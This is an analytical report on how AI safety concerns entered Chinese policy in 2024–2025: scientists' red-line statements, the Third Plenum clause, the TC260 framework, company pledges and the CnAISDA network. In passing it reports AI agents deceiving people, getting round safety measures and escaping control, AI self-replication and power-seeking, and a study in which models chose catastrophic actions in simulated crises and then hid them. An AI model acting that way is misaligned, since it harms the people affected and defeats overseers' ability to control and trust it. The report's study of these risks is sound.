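Yao has the highest scientific standing of the group but, as far as published profiles show, no seat on a government committee. His closest institutional link to policymaking is through Xue Lan, whose Institute for AI International Governance gives the government recommendations on AI. Yao chairs the institute's academic committee, and Zhang Ya-Qin is a member. The connection appears in Tsinghua SPPM's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024), a university notice about the May 2024 *Science* paper on extreme risks, which Yao, Xue and Zhang co-authored.

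Xi Jinping replied to a letter from Yao in a public letter dated 11 June 2024, three weeks after the *Science* paper came out. Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024) reports that Yao had written to him about his twenty years of teaching and research in China. Xi praised that work and asked him to go on training innovative talent and helping China towards self-reliance in science and technology. He did not endorse Yao's warnings in the letter, and its Chinese text contains neither "AI" nor *anquan* ("safety" or "security").

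The letter shows that Yao was in favour and that the warnings he had repeatedly signed had not damaged his position. That probably made it safer for other scientists to repeat them. Nothing in the letter suggests that Xi shared Yao's concern.

Xue Lan has the best formal access to government of the four, but less standing as a scientist because he studies technology policy and does not build AI systems. He has chaired the science ministry's expert committee and, according to Singer and colleagues, is an important outside adviser to the State Council. His signature made the red lines harder to dismiss as the worry of computer scientists with no experience of government.

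Zhang Ya-Qin's standing comes largely from his time at Baidu. Tsinghua AIR also lists him as a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government, but membership is an honour and does not mean officials consult him about AI.

Zeng Yi signed all three statements and also holds official posts. SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a conference biography, lists his roles on the national governance committee and the UN's advisory body on AI, and as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, several Beijing city government bureaus helped set up the institute on 3 September 2024. Zeng was therefore leading a government-backed institution when the Venice meeting began two days later. He has since supported a broader international appeal for limits on AI in a statement published by AI Red Lines.

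Three of the four also advised an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which the British government had commissioned and Yoshua Bengio led. The first version appeared at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and Sheehan names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin as its senior advisers. Singer and colleagues say that three leading Chinese scientists helped oversee the full International AI Safety Report of January 2025, but they name only Zeng, who was on the expert advisory panel, and Zhang Ya-Qin, who was a senior adviser. The third was probably Yao. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was on the writing team. These posts gave the scientists a say in how the evidence was presented internationally but did not give them any more authority in Beijing.

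### The argument in Shanghai

The scientists reached their largest domestic audience in July 2024, at the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual state-backed gathering in Shanghai. Yao spoke at the opening, about three weeks after Xi's letter. He compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people and asked whether humanity could live with it. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. He expected great destruction, either from the nature of the machines or from malicious users.

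Zhou Bowen, in his first public appearance as director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued for moving research effort towards safety. Under his "45-degree law", capability and safety should advance together, along the diagonal of a graph with one on each axis. Logogram points out that METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, had published a similar graph shortly before and may have influenced him.

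The principle is hard to apply because there is no common unit for measuring safety and capability. Zhou's laboratory later published a roadmap with three layers of safety techniques. The lowest trains a system to behave roughly as people want, the middle one lets people intervene in its workings, and the highest has the system examine its own conduct and values. Logogram finds some techniques oddly placed and sees the roadmap more as a set of research areas than a plan. It also credits the laboratory with much of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous capabilities, so Zhou was backing his argument with resources.

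Gao Wen disagreed with them about urgency. Sheehan reports that at the same conference he described AGI as a distant possibility. This is consistent with his earlier warnings of catastrophe, since a danger can be both enormous and far away. But an official with a growth target has good reason to leave a distant danger to a successor.

Xue Lan's tone was milder than Yao's. In remarks printed by *Xinmin Evening News* (2024), a Shanghai newspaper, he cited an analysis that AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets under the UN's sustainable development goals and might set back a few. He said China had already built a relatively complete system for governing the technology. He also called for serious attention to AI safety internationally and more dialogue between governments. Nothing in the printed remarks suggests that he had signed a warning of existential risk four months earlier. He may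 have suited his words to the occasion, but the difference shows why a signature is weak evidence of what an adviser tells officials in private.

At a forum on frontier safety that Concordia AI organised at the conference, Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the Oxford and Beijing statements, stressed how easily deliberate attacks could defeat existing safety methods. Yang Yaodong, another Beijing signatory, was also on the panel.

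### Scientists who were less alarmed

The signatories were unusual in their profession. Singer and colleagues describe the people behind China's later safety institute, several of whom had signed the statements, as a minority in a policy community still focused heavily on development and competitiveness. Sheehan found that most Chinese technical work on frontier safety came from leading universities and that the top AI companies published relatively little.

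Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China and a professor at Tsinghua, signed none of the statements. In a 2022 speech he dismissed the risk that people would misuse AI to create weapons, which the Beijing signatories later made a red line. He was more worried about deepfake fraud and about neural networks that were already hard to control although their intelligence was still rudimentary. But he has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops its own consciousness, and he wants systems to be thoroughly evaluated during development. He is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise such problems.

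Opinions differed even among the signatories. Huang Tiejun supported both the 2023 call to pause the training of giant models and the Beijing red lines. In a 2025 interview, he said that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. He has called for investment in dealing with risks to match the enthusiasm for development, but doubted that it would. Logogram notes that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which he chairs, has not been a major producer of safety research. Huang forecasts AGI around 2045, which may explain why he seems less hurried than Yao.

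Logogram also thinks it plausible that some Chinese experts talk about AI safety mainly to join an international class of farsighted scientists, especially if their interest is recent and thin. This is hard to believe of Yao or Zeng, who had raised the subject for years. It may well be true of some of those who signed once and then said little more. Many other Chinese researchers said nothing in public, and no one can tell from a list of signatures whether they disagreed, had no view or thought it wiser to keep quiet.

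### Safety as a public good

Also at WAIC, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of influential policy advisers released "AI Safety as Global Public Goods", a report with Xue as lead drafter. Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Lighthouses are the usual example. Companies tend to provide too little of these goods because they cannot charge everyone who benefits.

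The drafters wanted governments to treat the results of safety research in this way, including tools for assessing risk and libraries of shared resources. Governments would pay for the work, and international networks of safety institutions would distribute it widely. This proposal was much easier for Beijing to accept than the red lines because it put no duty on Chinese developers and did not subject Chinese law to foreign audit. It also fitted China's diplomacy, since only days before, the UN General Assembly had adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. Xue welcomed the resolution in his remarks.

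Some safety knowledge is dangerous to share. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may contain information useful to someone who wants to make one. Techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more capable. Researchers from several countries, including some at Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, wrote *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025). The paper describes a tension between spreading advances in safety and limiting the spread of capabilities with security or military uses. It also covers fairness between countries, since safety requirements could hold back the use of AI against poverty. It proposes further research and does not endorse specific policies.

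The signatories had used the phrase earlier, in the English version of the Oxford statement, which called AI safety "a global public good". The Chinese version used a looser expression, closer to "common interest of the world". The Chinese text from Venice, two months after the Shanghai report, used the economists' term for a public good. Xue's report may have settled the translation, though the record does not show who chose the words.

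### What Venice added

The third dialogue took place in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024. The scientists kept the Beijing red lines and worked out how a government could tell that a model was approaching one. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article by Gardels, contains the full recommendations. Gardels is a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the meeting.

The signatories proposed an early-warning threshold, a level of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Limited testing would be enough for models below the threshold, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the system's design makes serious harm unlikely, as engineers in other safety-critical fields already do. The signatories thought testing alone was too coarse to give such assurance. They suggested that governments could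 require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. Monitoring would continue after release, with automatic checks that could shut the model down if it operated outside the conditions covered by its safety case.

A hypothetical model that was getting better at hacking would first undergo routine tests. If these showed that it could complete several stages of an attack without help, it might cross the early-warning threshold but not reach the cyberattack red line. The developer would then need to make its case to the regulator before continuing. The Beijing statement had already put the burden of proof on developers, but it had no intermediate stage.

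The scientists proposed an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities. The body would ensure that states adopted minimum measures, including model registration, disclosure and "tripwires", and could later help to enforce common standards. Rival governments would need a way to check each other's claims before they could rely on them. The scientists also called for research into ways to do this without seeing each other's secrets, through audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips.

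In Beijing, the signatories had called on developers and government funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety. In Venice they asked for less, proposing independent funds for safety and verification research that should "eventually" reach a third of AI research and development. They presented the statement to a group of policymakers on the second day, as they had in Beijing. IDAIS's account lists Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, among the guests, but no Chinese official.

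## July to December 2024: AI safety enters party and regulatory documents

The Central Committee held its Third Plenum from 15 to 18 July 2024. Party leaders have traditionally used this session, held about once every five years, to announce major economic reforms. The 1978 Third Plenum began Reform and Opening Up. According to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, the 2024 Decision runs to 50 pages and contains 300 reform measures, all due by 2029. One measure, twelve characters long in Chinese, is about AI safety: 建立人工智能安全监管制度.

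The party's official English translation of this clause, carried on the Beijing Municipal Government's website, is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence." Sheehan suggests a more literal wording, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." "Oversight" is milder, since it could mean only asking a think tank for a yearly report, whereas the Chinese term, *jianguan* (监管), is the usual word for what regulators do to banks and drug makers. Someone who reads only the English might therefore expect less of the clause than a Chinese official would.

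In the same passage, the leaders wanted to "improve" or "strengthen" what China already had for emergencies, food, drugs, biological risks and cybersecurity, but they used "establish" (*jianli*) only for AI. By July 2024 the CAC had been registering algorithms and requiring safety/security assessments for about two years, so the leaders apparently did not regard those rules as a system for regulating AI safety, or at least not as a complete one.

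### The company the clause keeps

The clause is in item 51, on "public security governance", in the Decision's thirteenth part, which covers national security. The item starts with major emergencies and disaster relief, then covers workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and early warning of biological threats. AI comes last, in the same sentence as cybersecurity in the Chinese text.

Sheehan infers from this context that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. He is confident that they did not mean the content chatbots produce, because they dealt with that in Item 40, in the part on culture. That item covers the management of news and online opinion and calls for improving the "mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence".

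The China Media Project combined the two passages that September and presented the safety system as a way to manage generative AI. The Decision's layout is evidence against this reading, since the passages are eleven items apart and in parts with different purposes.

But the placement does not show that the leaders were worried about loss of control. An official could class AI with industrial accidents because a faulty system might bring down a power grid, without considering a machine that resists being switched off. Another could see cybersecurity in the same sentence and conclude that the job was to protect models from hackers. The other threats listed narrow the meaning of *anquan* in the clause, but the leaders did not repeat the principle of human control that Xi had announced nine months earlier. Concordia AI later described the plenum's wording as vague compared with what the Politburo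 adopted in April 2025.

The leaders also did not assign the job of building the new AI safety system to the CAC, the industry ministry or anyone else, although in item 60 they called for a responsible department and a timetable for each reform. Several parts of the state were competing to lead on AI governance at the time, according to Sheehan, and the drafters did not settle that dispute.

### What the commentaries added

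After a plenum, party publishers issue study guides that explain its decisions to members. Study Press, under the party's Publicity Department, and the Party Building Books Publishing Press, under its Organisation Department, jointly compiled a guide of a hundred questions and answers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, translated excerpts under the title *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. Question 97 is about the AI clause. The translation renders the same Chinese words as "AI safety" in the question and "AI security" in the answer.

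The compilers warned that AI could change the structure of employment, disrupt law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. They did not mention weapons or loss of control, although they named large models as the breakthrough that made regulation necessary. They came closest when they asked officials to assess "unpredictable security risks" and look for blind spots in each disruptive innovation. This wording is broad enough to include loss of control, but it would not have introduced the idea to officials who had never heard of it.

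The compilers were blunter about economic growth, wanting China to learn from past cases of "development first, governance later" and to give up growth that came at the expense of safety. It is notable that party publishers printed this, because Chinese policy advisers like to quote an old party phrase that Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The guide proposed developing and governing at the same time, which gives no guidance to officials who have to choose between them.

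The compilers also favored regulation for diplomatic reasons, as they wanted China to help lead global governance. They cited American standards, the European Union's AI rules and the British safety summit as evidence that every major power was acting. They also objected to "walled gardens" in AI, a complaint about technology controls. A government with these aims would want a safety system partly to show it to other countries.

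In the weeks after the plenum, *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, published an opinion article that came much closer to the scientists' language. Sheehan reports that it stressed the risks of large models and called for research into "frontier safety technology", including ways to keep general-purpose models safe and controllable. He does not name the author, so the article's importance is hard to judge, since an article by a minister would mean far more than one by a professor. His summary does not specify which dangers the author had in mind, and it does not mention biological weapons, extinction or any proposal to impose a duty on developers.

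Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, was better placed than any commentator to turn the Decision into rules. Xinhua's *China sees dynamic generative AI services with 190 models in use* (2024) reports on an interview of 12 August in which he named leaks of personal data, false information and breaches of intellectual property as the risks to prevent. He also wanted to protect "ideological security" as new internet technologies spread. The Global Times quoted him on the need to prevent "the abuse of generative AI". Neither English report mentions weapons or loss of control. Concordia AI's summary of the interview does not mention them either, but it includes a promise to develop standards for safety testing and emergency response, which could eventually cover those dangers.

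Xinhua linked Zhuang's remarks to item 40, the passage about generative AI and online content, which is the CAC's main business, so the interview should not be read as the agency's interpretation of the safety clause. More than 190 generative AI models had registered by then, with over 600 million registered users in total. Zhuang promised to simplify the filing process and reduce companies' compliance costs, and he called for more work on computing chips, algorithm frameworks and Chinese-language training data. The CAC, the lead regulator, was therefore promising to ease existing regulation less than a month after the leadership had called for a new system of AI safety regulation.

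State media sometimes described AI risks in more alarming terms than officials did. On 17 July, while the plenum was still sitting, Xinhua published an article about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It covered the risk that agents might deceive people, get round safety measures and escape human control, and it referred to the *Science* paper that Andrew Yao and Xue Lan had co-written. The timing is not evidence that the scientists prompted the clause, since drafters write such texts well before the meeting that adopts them.

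Two weeks later Wu Shizhong, a former head of the state secrets administration, told an internet security conference that research on AI safety lagged far behind research on new capabilities. He wanted this research to cover the safety of the models themselves, their protection from attack, and ethics. Given his background, the talk suggests that concern about the models had spread beyond the scientists who signed joint statements.

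The guide, the article and the interview offer different interpretations. Sheehan concluded in August 2024 that the party saw AI as a possible threat to public safety and planned to act, but that outsiders could not tell which risks it meant or what it would do about them. The interpretations may have differed because each author described the part of the problem within his own job, and the leadership had not yet told them to do otherwise.

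### The first AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* was far more specific. The standards committee published it on 9 September 2024 at a forum during the CAC's Cybersecurity Publicity Week. Concordia AI reports that TC260 issued it to help carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The China Media Project used it to get an idea of what the plenum's safety system might contain. TC260 had probably started work before the plenum, as seven weeks is a short time to write such a detailed document from scratch.

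The framework separates risks that come from the technology itself from risks that come from its use. The "inherent" risks fall into three classes:

- models and algorithms, such as reasoning so hard to follow that engineers cannot predict a system's output or trace its mistakes
- data, such as training material that someone has deliberately "poisoned"
- AI systems, meaning the wider set of software and equipment around a model

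The risks of using AI fall into four classes: harm in cyberspace, harm in the real world, "cognitive" harm to what people know and believe, and ethical harm. The listed risks include crime, accidental leaks of state secrets, racial and gender discrimination, and "malicious" attempts by other countries to block the AI supply chain. TC260 also worried that AI might overturn traditional ideas about employment, childbirth and education, and so disturb the social order.

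Two entries match the scientists' warnings. One is the misuse of AI in fields with both civilian and military uses, where Concordia AI highlights biological weapons and cyberattacks. The other is last on the list. In the China Media Project's translation, TC260 does not rule out that AI could obtain outside resources by itself, reproduce, become self-aware and pursue power, with the risk of its "seeking to compete with humans for control". This states the scientists' concern much more explicitly than the word *anquan* does.

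The Beijing red lines had included replication and power seeking six months earlier, but not self-awareness, which was central to Gao Wen's 2021 paper. TC260's own technical document for generative AI had already mentioned self-replication and deception in February 2024, a month before the Beijing meeting, so TC260 did not necessarily copy from the scientists. By then these ideas were widely known among people who followed the subject.

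Concordia AI calls the framework's treatment of frontier risks "substantial", while the China Media Project calls the passage on AI seizing control a "final flourish" on a lengthy list. The countermeasures support the second description. TC260 proposed technical measures and broader ones for governments, companies and the public, but as Concordia AI notes, few of the technical measures address the frontier risks. The framework has no test for whether a model can copy itself to another server, and no advice on what to do if one does. The closest measures are general calls for research into how models reach their answers, for tracking and sharing information about safety incidents, and for international cooperation on standards.

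TC260 also recommended making AI systems more explainable and predictable, though the China Media Project points out that nobody yet knew how to do this with large language models. The committee advised the public to read service agreements carefully before using a product.

The framework has no legal force. The China Media Project compares it to a roadmap or even a wishlist, which later standards and notices would fill in. Chinese regulators favoured this approach, which they called "small incisions", because they could adjust a standard faster than a comprehensive statute. TC260 released version 2.0 a year later, in September 2025. But the approach also lets regulators start where they already have experience, which in 2024 was online content.

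On 14 September, five days after the framework came out, the CAC published draft rules on labelling AI-generated material. Companies would have to put visible and hidden marks on such text, images, audio and video, and platforms would have to add warnings. TC260 had asked for labelling rules in the framework, and that recommendation moved towards legal force almost at once, unlike the one about machines competing for control. The CAC had required marks on AI-generated video since 2022, but the China Media Project found that some major companies would remove them for paying subscribers.

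### What the companies promised

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines, became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments were voluntary, but each signatory agreed to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable and to explain how it would keep its models below them. Signatories also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it below the thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds and no regulator checked them, but outsiders would at least have a published standard to hold it to.

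On 23 September, Alibaba Cloud and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published a report on the safety of large models. They treated controllability as a key part of model safety and expressed concern about autonomous robots and the use of language models in finance, chemicals and the nuclear industry. But the main application risks they listed were content that violates public safety or ethics, and misuse by users. They recommended training models on data that reflects human values, testing how well models withstand attack, and making models easier to interpret.

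Alibaba was also one of the seventeen Chinese firms that signed the December 2024 safety pledge from the AI Industry Alliance of China, a body closely tied to CAICT. The signatories promised to set up teams and procedures for managing risk and to test their models, including by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They also promised to protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can and cannot do, and support research on frontier safety.

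The December pledge sets no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, so the companies that signed it did not commit to withholding one. If a company's testers found that its new model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, the Seoul commitments would require the company to compare the result with its threshold and withhold the model if it could not reduce the danger. Under the December pledge, the company could release the model as long as it had run the test and was open about the model's limitations. Nothing in the Third Plenum Decision or the framework would have prevented the release, and the CAC's review before a public launch mainly covered content.

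The lack of thresholds also helps explain why observers could disagree so widely about what the pledge meant. To set a threshold, a company has to name a capability it fears, such as helping with weapons or self-replication. But it can promise to red-team its models without saying whether testers will look for nerve agent instructions or forbidden answers about the Tiananmen massacre. Companies had good commercial reasons to look for the forbidden answers first, since the China Media Project's researchers often found it easy to get politically forbidden content out of Chinese models.

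The pledge brought in companies that the scientists had not reached, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. It probably attracted them partly because it required less of them. Much of it described precautions that a careful company would take anyway, and a firm that depends on official approval has little to gain by refusing to sign.

Regulators could have turned such promises into requirements without waiting for a national AI law. Sheehan pointed out in August 2024 that several Chinese laboratories, some of them linked to the state, were already testing models for frontier risks, and that a regulation could require developers to pass those tests. He thought the creation of a Chinese counterpart to the British and American safety institutes would be an even stronger signal. There had been rumours all year that leading figures in Chinese AI were lobbying for one and that the government was seriously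 considering it, but the government had made no official statement.

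## February 2025: a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes

On 11 February 2025, eight universities, laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the rumoured Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes, alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. CnAISDA brought together several of the scientists who had signed the Beijing red lines, but in its first year it had no known staff or budget of its own.

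### From a conference panel to Paris

Britain and the United States had announced AI safety institutes at Bletchley, and Chinese interest in a similar body became visible in June 2024 at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference. Singer and colleagues, whose history of CnAISDA draws on dozens of interviews, report that several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in response to comments by Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns on AI risk.

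The Third Plenum's clause on AI safety came a month later, and many observers thought it hinted at an institute that would test frontier models within China. The *People's Daily* article on "frontier safety technology" seemed to support this interpretation, but Singer and colleagues identify its author as a senior official in Jiangsu province, so it was hardly a central government plan.

Several groups then tried to claim the role. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, a Shanghai group launched in July, and in September Zeng became head of the city-backed Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. A profile on the website of Liu Chao Lab, at Beijing Normal University, describes the institute as sharing its work with other provinces and amplifying "China's voice".

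Also in September, in a speech at the United Nations, Zeng showed a slide that presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. A website with the same Chinese name had appeared by then. It listed no people or organisations, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025).

The government announced nothing for months. In October 2024, Elmgren and Guest still found no national institute, so in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* they looked for Chinese organisations doing similar work. Three of the five they considered most promising became founding members of CnAISDA: CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. A fourth, Xue Lan's institute, is at Tsinghua University, which also joined.

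The delay hurt China diplomatically in November, when an international network of safety institutes first met in San Francisco. Individual Chinese experts attended some sessions, but China was not among the ten members. DigiChina reports three explanations offered privately: the Chinese bureaucracy had moved too slowly, the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. All three are plausible. Whether or not Beijing was concerned about catastrophe, it now had a diplomatic reason to name a counterpart.

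### Eight members and no director

CnAISDA's founding members fall into three groups:

- universities and research institutes: Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where Zeng works
- state-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao heads
- think tanks under the industry ministry: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

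Unlike the other institutions involved, CCID has little previous work on AI. It provides support to more than twenty industry bodies, including the semiconductor association, and may do the same for CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues also suggest that it may be there to represent industrial development interests among the many safety advocates.

CnAISDA included neither the Beijing institute nor its Shanghai rival, but its website listed Zeng as one of ten experts. In November 2025, Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University launched a separate international research network on AI development and governance, according to a notice carried by Liu Chao Lab.

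When the website appeared, it named no director and gave a contact address and telephone number at Tsinghua. Yao's Shanghai institute and Xue's institute at Tsinghua organised the launch. This arrangement made Tsinghua central without formally putting it in charge of the others. It also meant the government did not have to choose among institutions with competing claims. Canada, France and India had also spread the job across existing organisations.

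CnAISDA's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts "development" first. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders may have wanted to emphasise safety to foreigners and growth at home. If so, they were inconsistent, because the organisers' own English report on the launch, the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), uses both orders. The Chinese name also uses the word for "network", not "association". The founders may have avoided "network" in English because the group that met in San Francisco was already called a network.

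### Fu Ying's part

Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs and ambassador to Britain, became CnAISDA's main public advocate, although its website did not list her. She heads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and is honorary chair of Xue's institute. She had worked on the subject before ChatGPT drew wide attention to it, and led the development of a set of AI principles in 2019. Her centre holds talks on AI and national security with American think tanks.

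At a panel held around the opening of the Paris summit, someone asked Fu Ying why China had no AI safety institute. She replied that China had set up an equivalent "with government support", and that it had chosen a network so that the many departments, institutions and companies working on AI safety could all take part, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025).

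Fu (2025) made the same case in the *South China Morning Post*, in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*. She listed three Chinese concerns, which were the risks of present applications, the risks of future AI, and geopolitics. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that people could probably keep AI under control if China and the United States worked together, but that machines were more likely to gain the upper hand if countries used advanced AI against each other. She blamed American technology restrictions for souring relations. An official could approve of her argument without accepting that AI might escape control, since it also supported China's case against export controls.

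### The launch document

The organisers counted more than 60 experts at the launch and over 140,000 viewers online. They distributed a six-point initiative, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in English and Chinese. The drafters wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI risks, and safety institutes to share their methods and findings. They also called for cooperation against terrorists and criminals who use AI, more exchange of information on safety standards, joint technical research, and help for countries with less capacity to govern AI.

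Two passages go further. The first calls for the international community to know about the most advanced systems and be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The second calls on scientists and governments to agree on red lines and set "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks" to humans.

The idea of an early-warning threshold had appeared five months earlier in the Venice statement, which Yao, Xue and Fu had all signed. The Paris text left out the Venice call for developers above the threshold to provide a safety case, and it did not specify who would set the thresholds. It encouraged countries to spend more on safety research but dropped the Venice target of a third of research budgets.

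The Chinese text is weaker still. It calls for "early warning" (预警) about such systems but does not mention "thresholds". A government could meet the Chinese version by issuing an alert when it became worried, whereas a threshold requires someone to decide in advance how much capability is too much. This is the reverse of the Oxford statement, which was slightly firmer in Chinese, though the difference may just be loose translation.

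### Open models: Fu against Bengio

Fu was on a panel with Yoshua Bengio, whose International AI Safety Report had come out two weeks earlier. She thanked him for the "very, very long" document and admitted that she had not finished the Chinese translation, which was about 400 pages long. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* describes their exchanges as heated.

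They disagreed over open-source models, which others can download, inspect and adapt. Many leading Chinese developers release their models this way. Fu argued that openness gives people a better chance of finding and fixing problems, and that the secrecy of large American companies was more worrying. In her article she added that open release fitted a Chinese belief in developing AI to benefit people, though she acknowledged the risks.

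Bengio objected that criminals could misuse open models, but he conceded that safety problems were easier to find in DeepSeek's open model than in ChatGPT.

Fu's argument works best for accidental faults, which outside researchers can find and report. It is much weaker for deliberate misuse, because a criminal who has downloaded a model can remove its safeguards and has no reason to install the developer's later repairs. Open release also complicates the aim in CnAISDA's own initiative of curbing the spread of dangerous models, since nobody can easily do that once thousands of people have copies. The drafters did not explain how they would reconcile that aim with open release.

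### What it can do, compared with the British institute

The British institute started as a new government organisation with funding and technical staff. The figures below, from Singer and colleagues, compare the institute at its founding with CnAISDA in June 2025.

| | British institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Form | New government body | Coalition of existing institutions |
| Full-time staff | More than 100 | No dedicated staff apparent |
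| Annual budget | £50 million | No separate budget apparent |
| Access to models | Works with AI companies to evaluate their systems | No comparable arrangement reported |
| Testing | Tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks | Left to its members |

In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers in October 2025, the same three researchers still found no dedicated staff or budget for CnAISDA and no Chinese-language website. They called it more of an "engagement platform" than the supervision system the plenum had seemed to promise.

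CnAISDA's members can do some of the work that it can't. One of them, CAICT, has tested AI systems for other organisations since 2018. Elmgren and Guest found that its safety tests covered gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality", as well as "anti-human inclinations" and models demanding rights for themselves. Companies probably take part because a good score helps them sell their products. CAICT invited companies to register for another round in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. These tests can be useful, but they don't give CnAISDA the power to demand a model or delay its release.

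Other members study how models behave without instructions to do harm. In March 2025 a team including Xu Wei, a Tsinghua computer scientist listed among CnAISDA's experts, published an experiment with 12 language models acting as agents in simulated crises such as wars and pandemics. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, the team ran 14,400 simulations and found that many models chose catastrophic actions by themselves and then tried to hide them. Models that reasoned better were often more dangerous. A simulation differs greatly from a real weapons system, but an institute with its own testers would want to repeat this kind of work on each new model.

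### A victory or a delegation?

Singer and colleagues call CnAISDA a "significant victory" for the people in China who had long warned of catastrophic risk. It gave Yao, Xue and their colleagues a recognised platform, and its initiative used their language. When France and India announced their own institutes in January 2025, neither country mentioned that advanced AI might be difficult to control. The Chinese government could have set up a respectable counterpart with an equally mild agenda, so the scientists probably influenced what CnAISDA talked about.

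Its stated purpose and the way it was launched support the view that it is mainly a body to represent China abroad. Xue told the Paris audience that it would represent the Chinese side in dialogue with safety institutes around the world. Its founders launched it in a foreign capital, with a website only in English. Singer and colleagues themselves think the government supported it largely to take part in global discussions.

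Both readings can be true, because the scientists and the government had different reasons for wanting the same body, but the second better explains CnAISDA's lack of power. If the government had been worried enough about loss of control to want its own examiners, it would have had to give them money and access to models. As far as is known, it gave CnAISDA neither. It was also cautious about endorsing the body publicly. Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the Paris summit as Xi's special representative, but Concordia AI found no public endorsement of CnAISDA by a government representative at the time.

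The endorsement came in July, when Huo Fupeng, head of a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission, said publicly that institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Singer and colleagues had already suspected that the commission was its sponsor. Huo's statement is consistent with their suspicion but does not establish which department gave the support. On the scale set out earlier, CnAISDA had reached the third step, a state-backed institution, although its members still held most of its capacity.

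### After the launch

American policy soon made CnAISDA's diplomatic work harder. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers. The listing did not forbid ordinary conversation, but AI Frontiers' contributors expected it to discourage technical exchanges. Other governments were more open to contact. Singapore had worked with the Beijing academy on testing models, and the British institute had previously approached Chinese organisations.

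CnAISDA's first major public activity after Paris was a three-hour plenary session at WAIC in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. It was the conference's first main session on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Yao, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton took part. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. His warning mattered more than another from a computer scientist because of his position.

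At the session, CAICT and other members released a revised December 2024 company pledge. They added a promise to cooperate internationally and widened the promise on frontier research to cover preventing misuse in "high-risk scenarios". But they removed its references to AI agents and robots and did not specify which frontier risks they meant. The full text, which the Chinese security news site Secrss reprinted from CAICT, still lets companies set their own "risk baselines".

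Accounts differ on who supported the revision. Concordia AI reports that a new website listed five companies in addition to the original seventeen, while AI Frontiers' contributors say that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round. The website may have carried over the earlier signatures. CAICT had collected 43 examples of how companies were carrying out the pledge, but Concordia AI found them too general to reveal much about any one company's practices.

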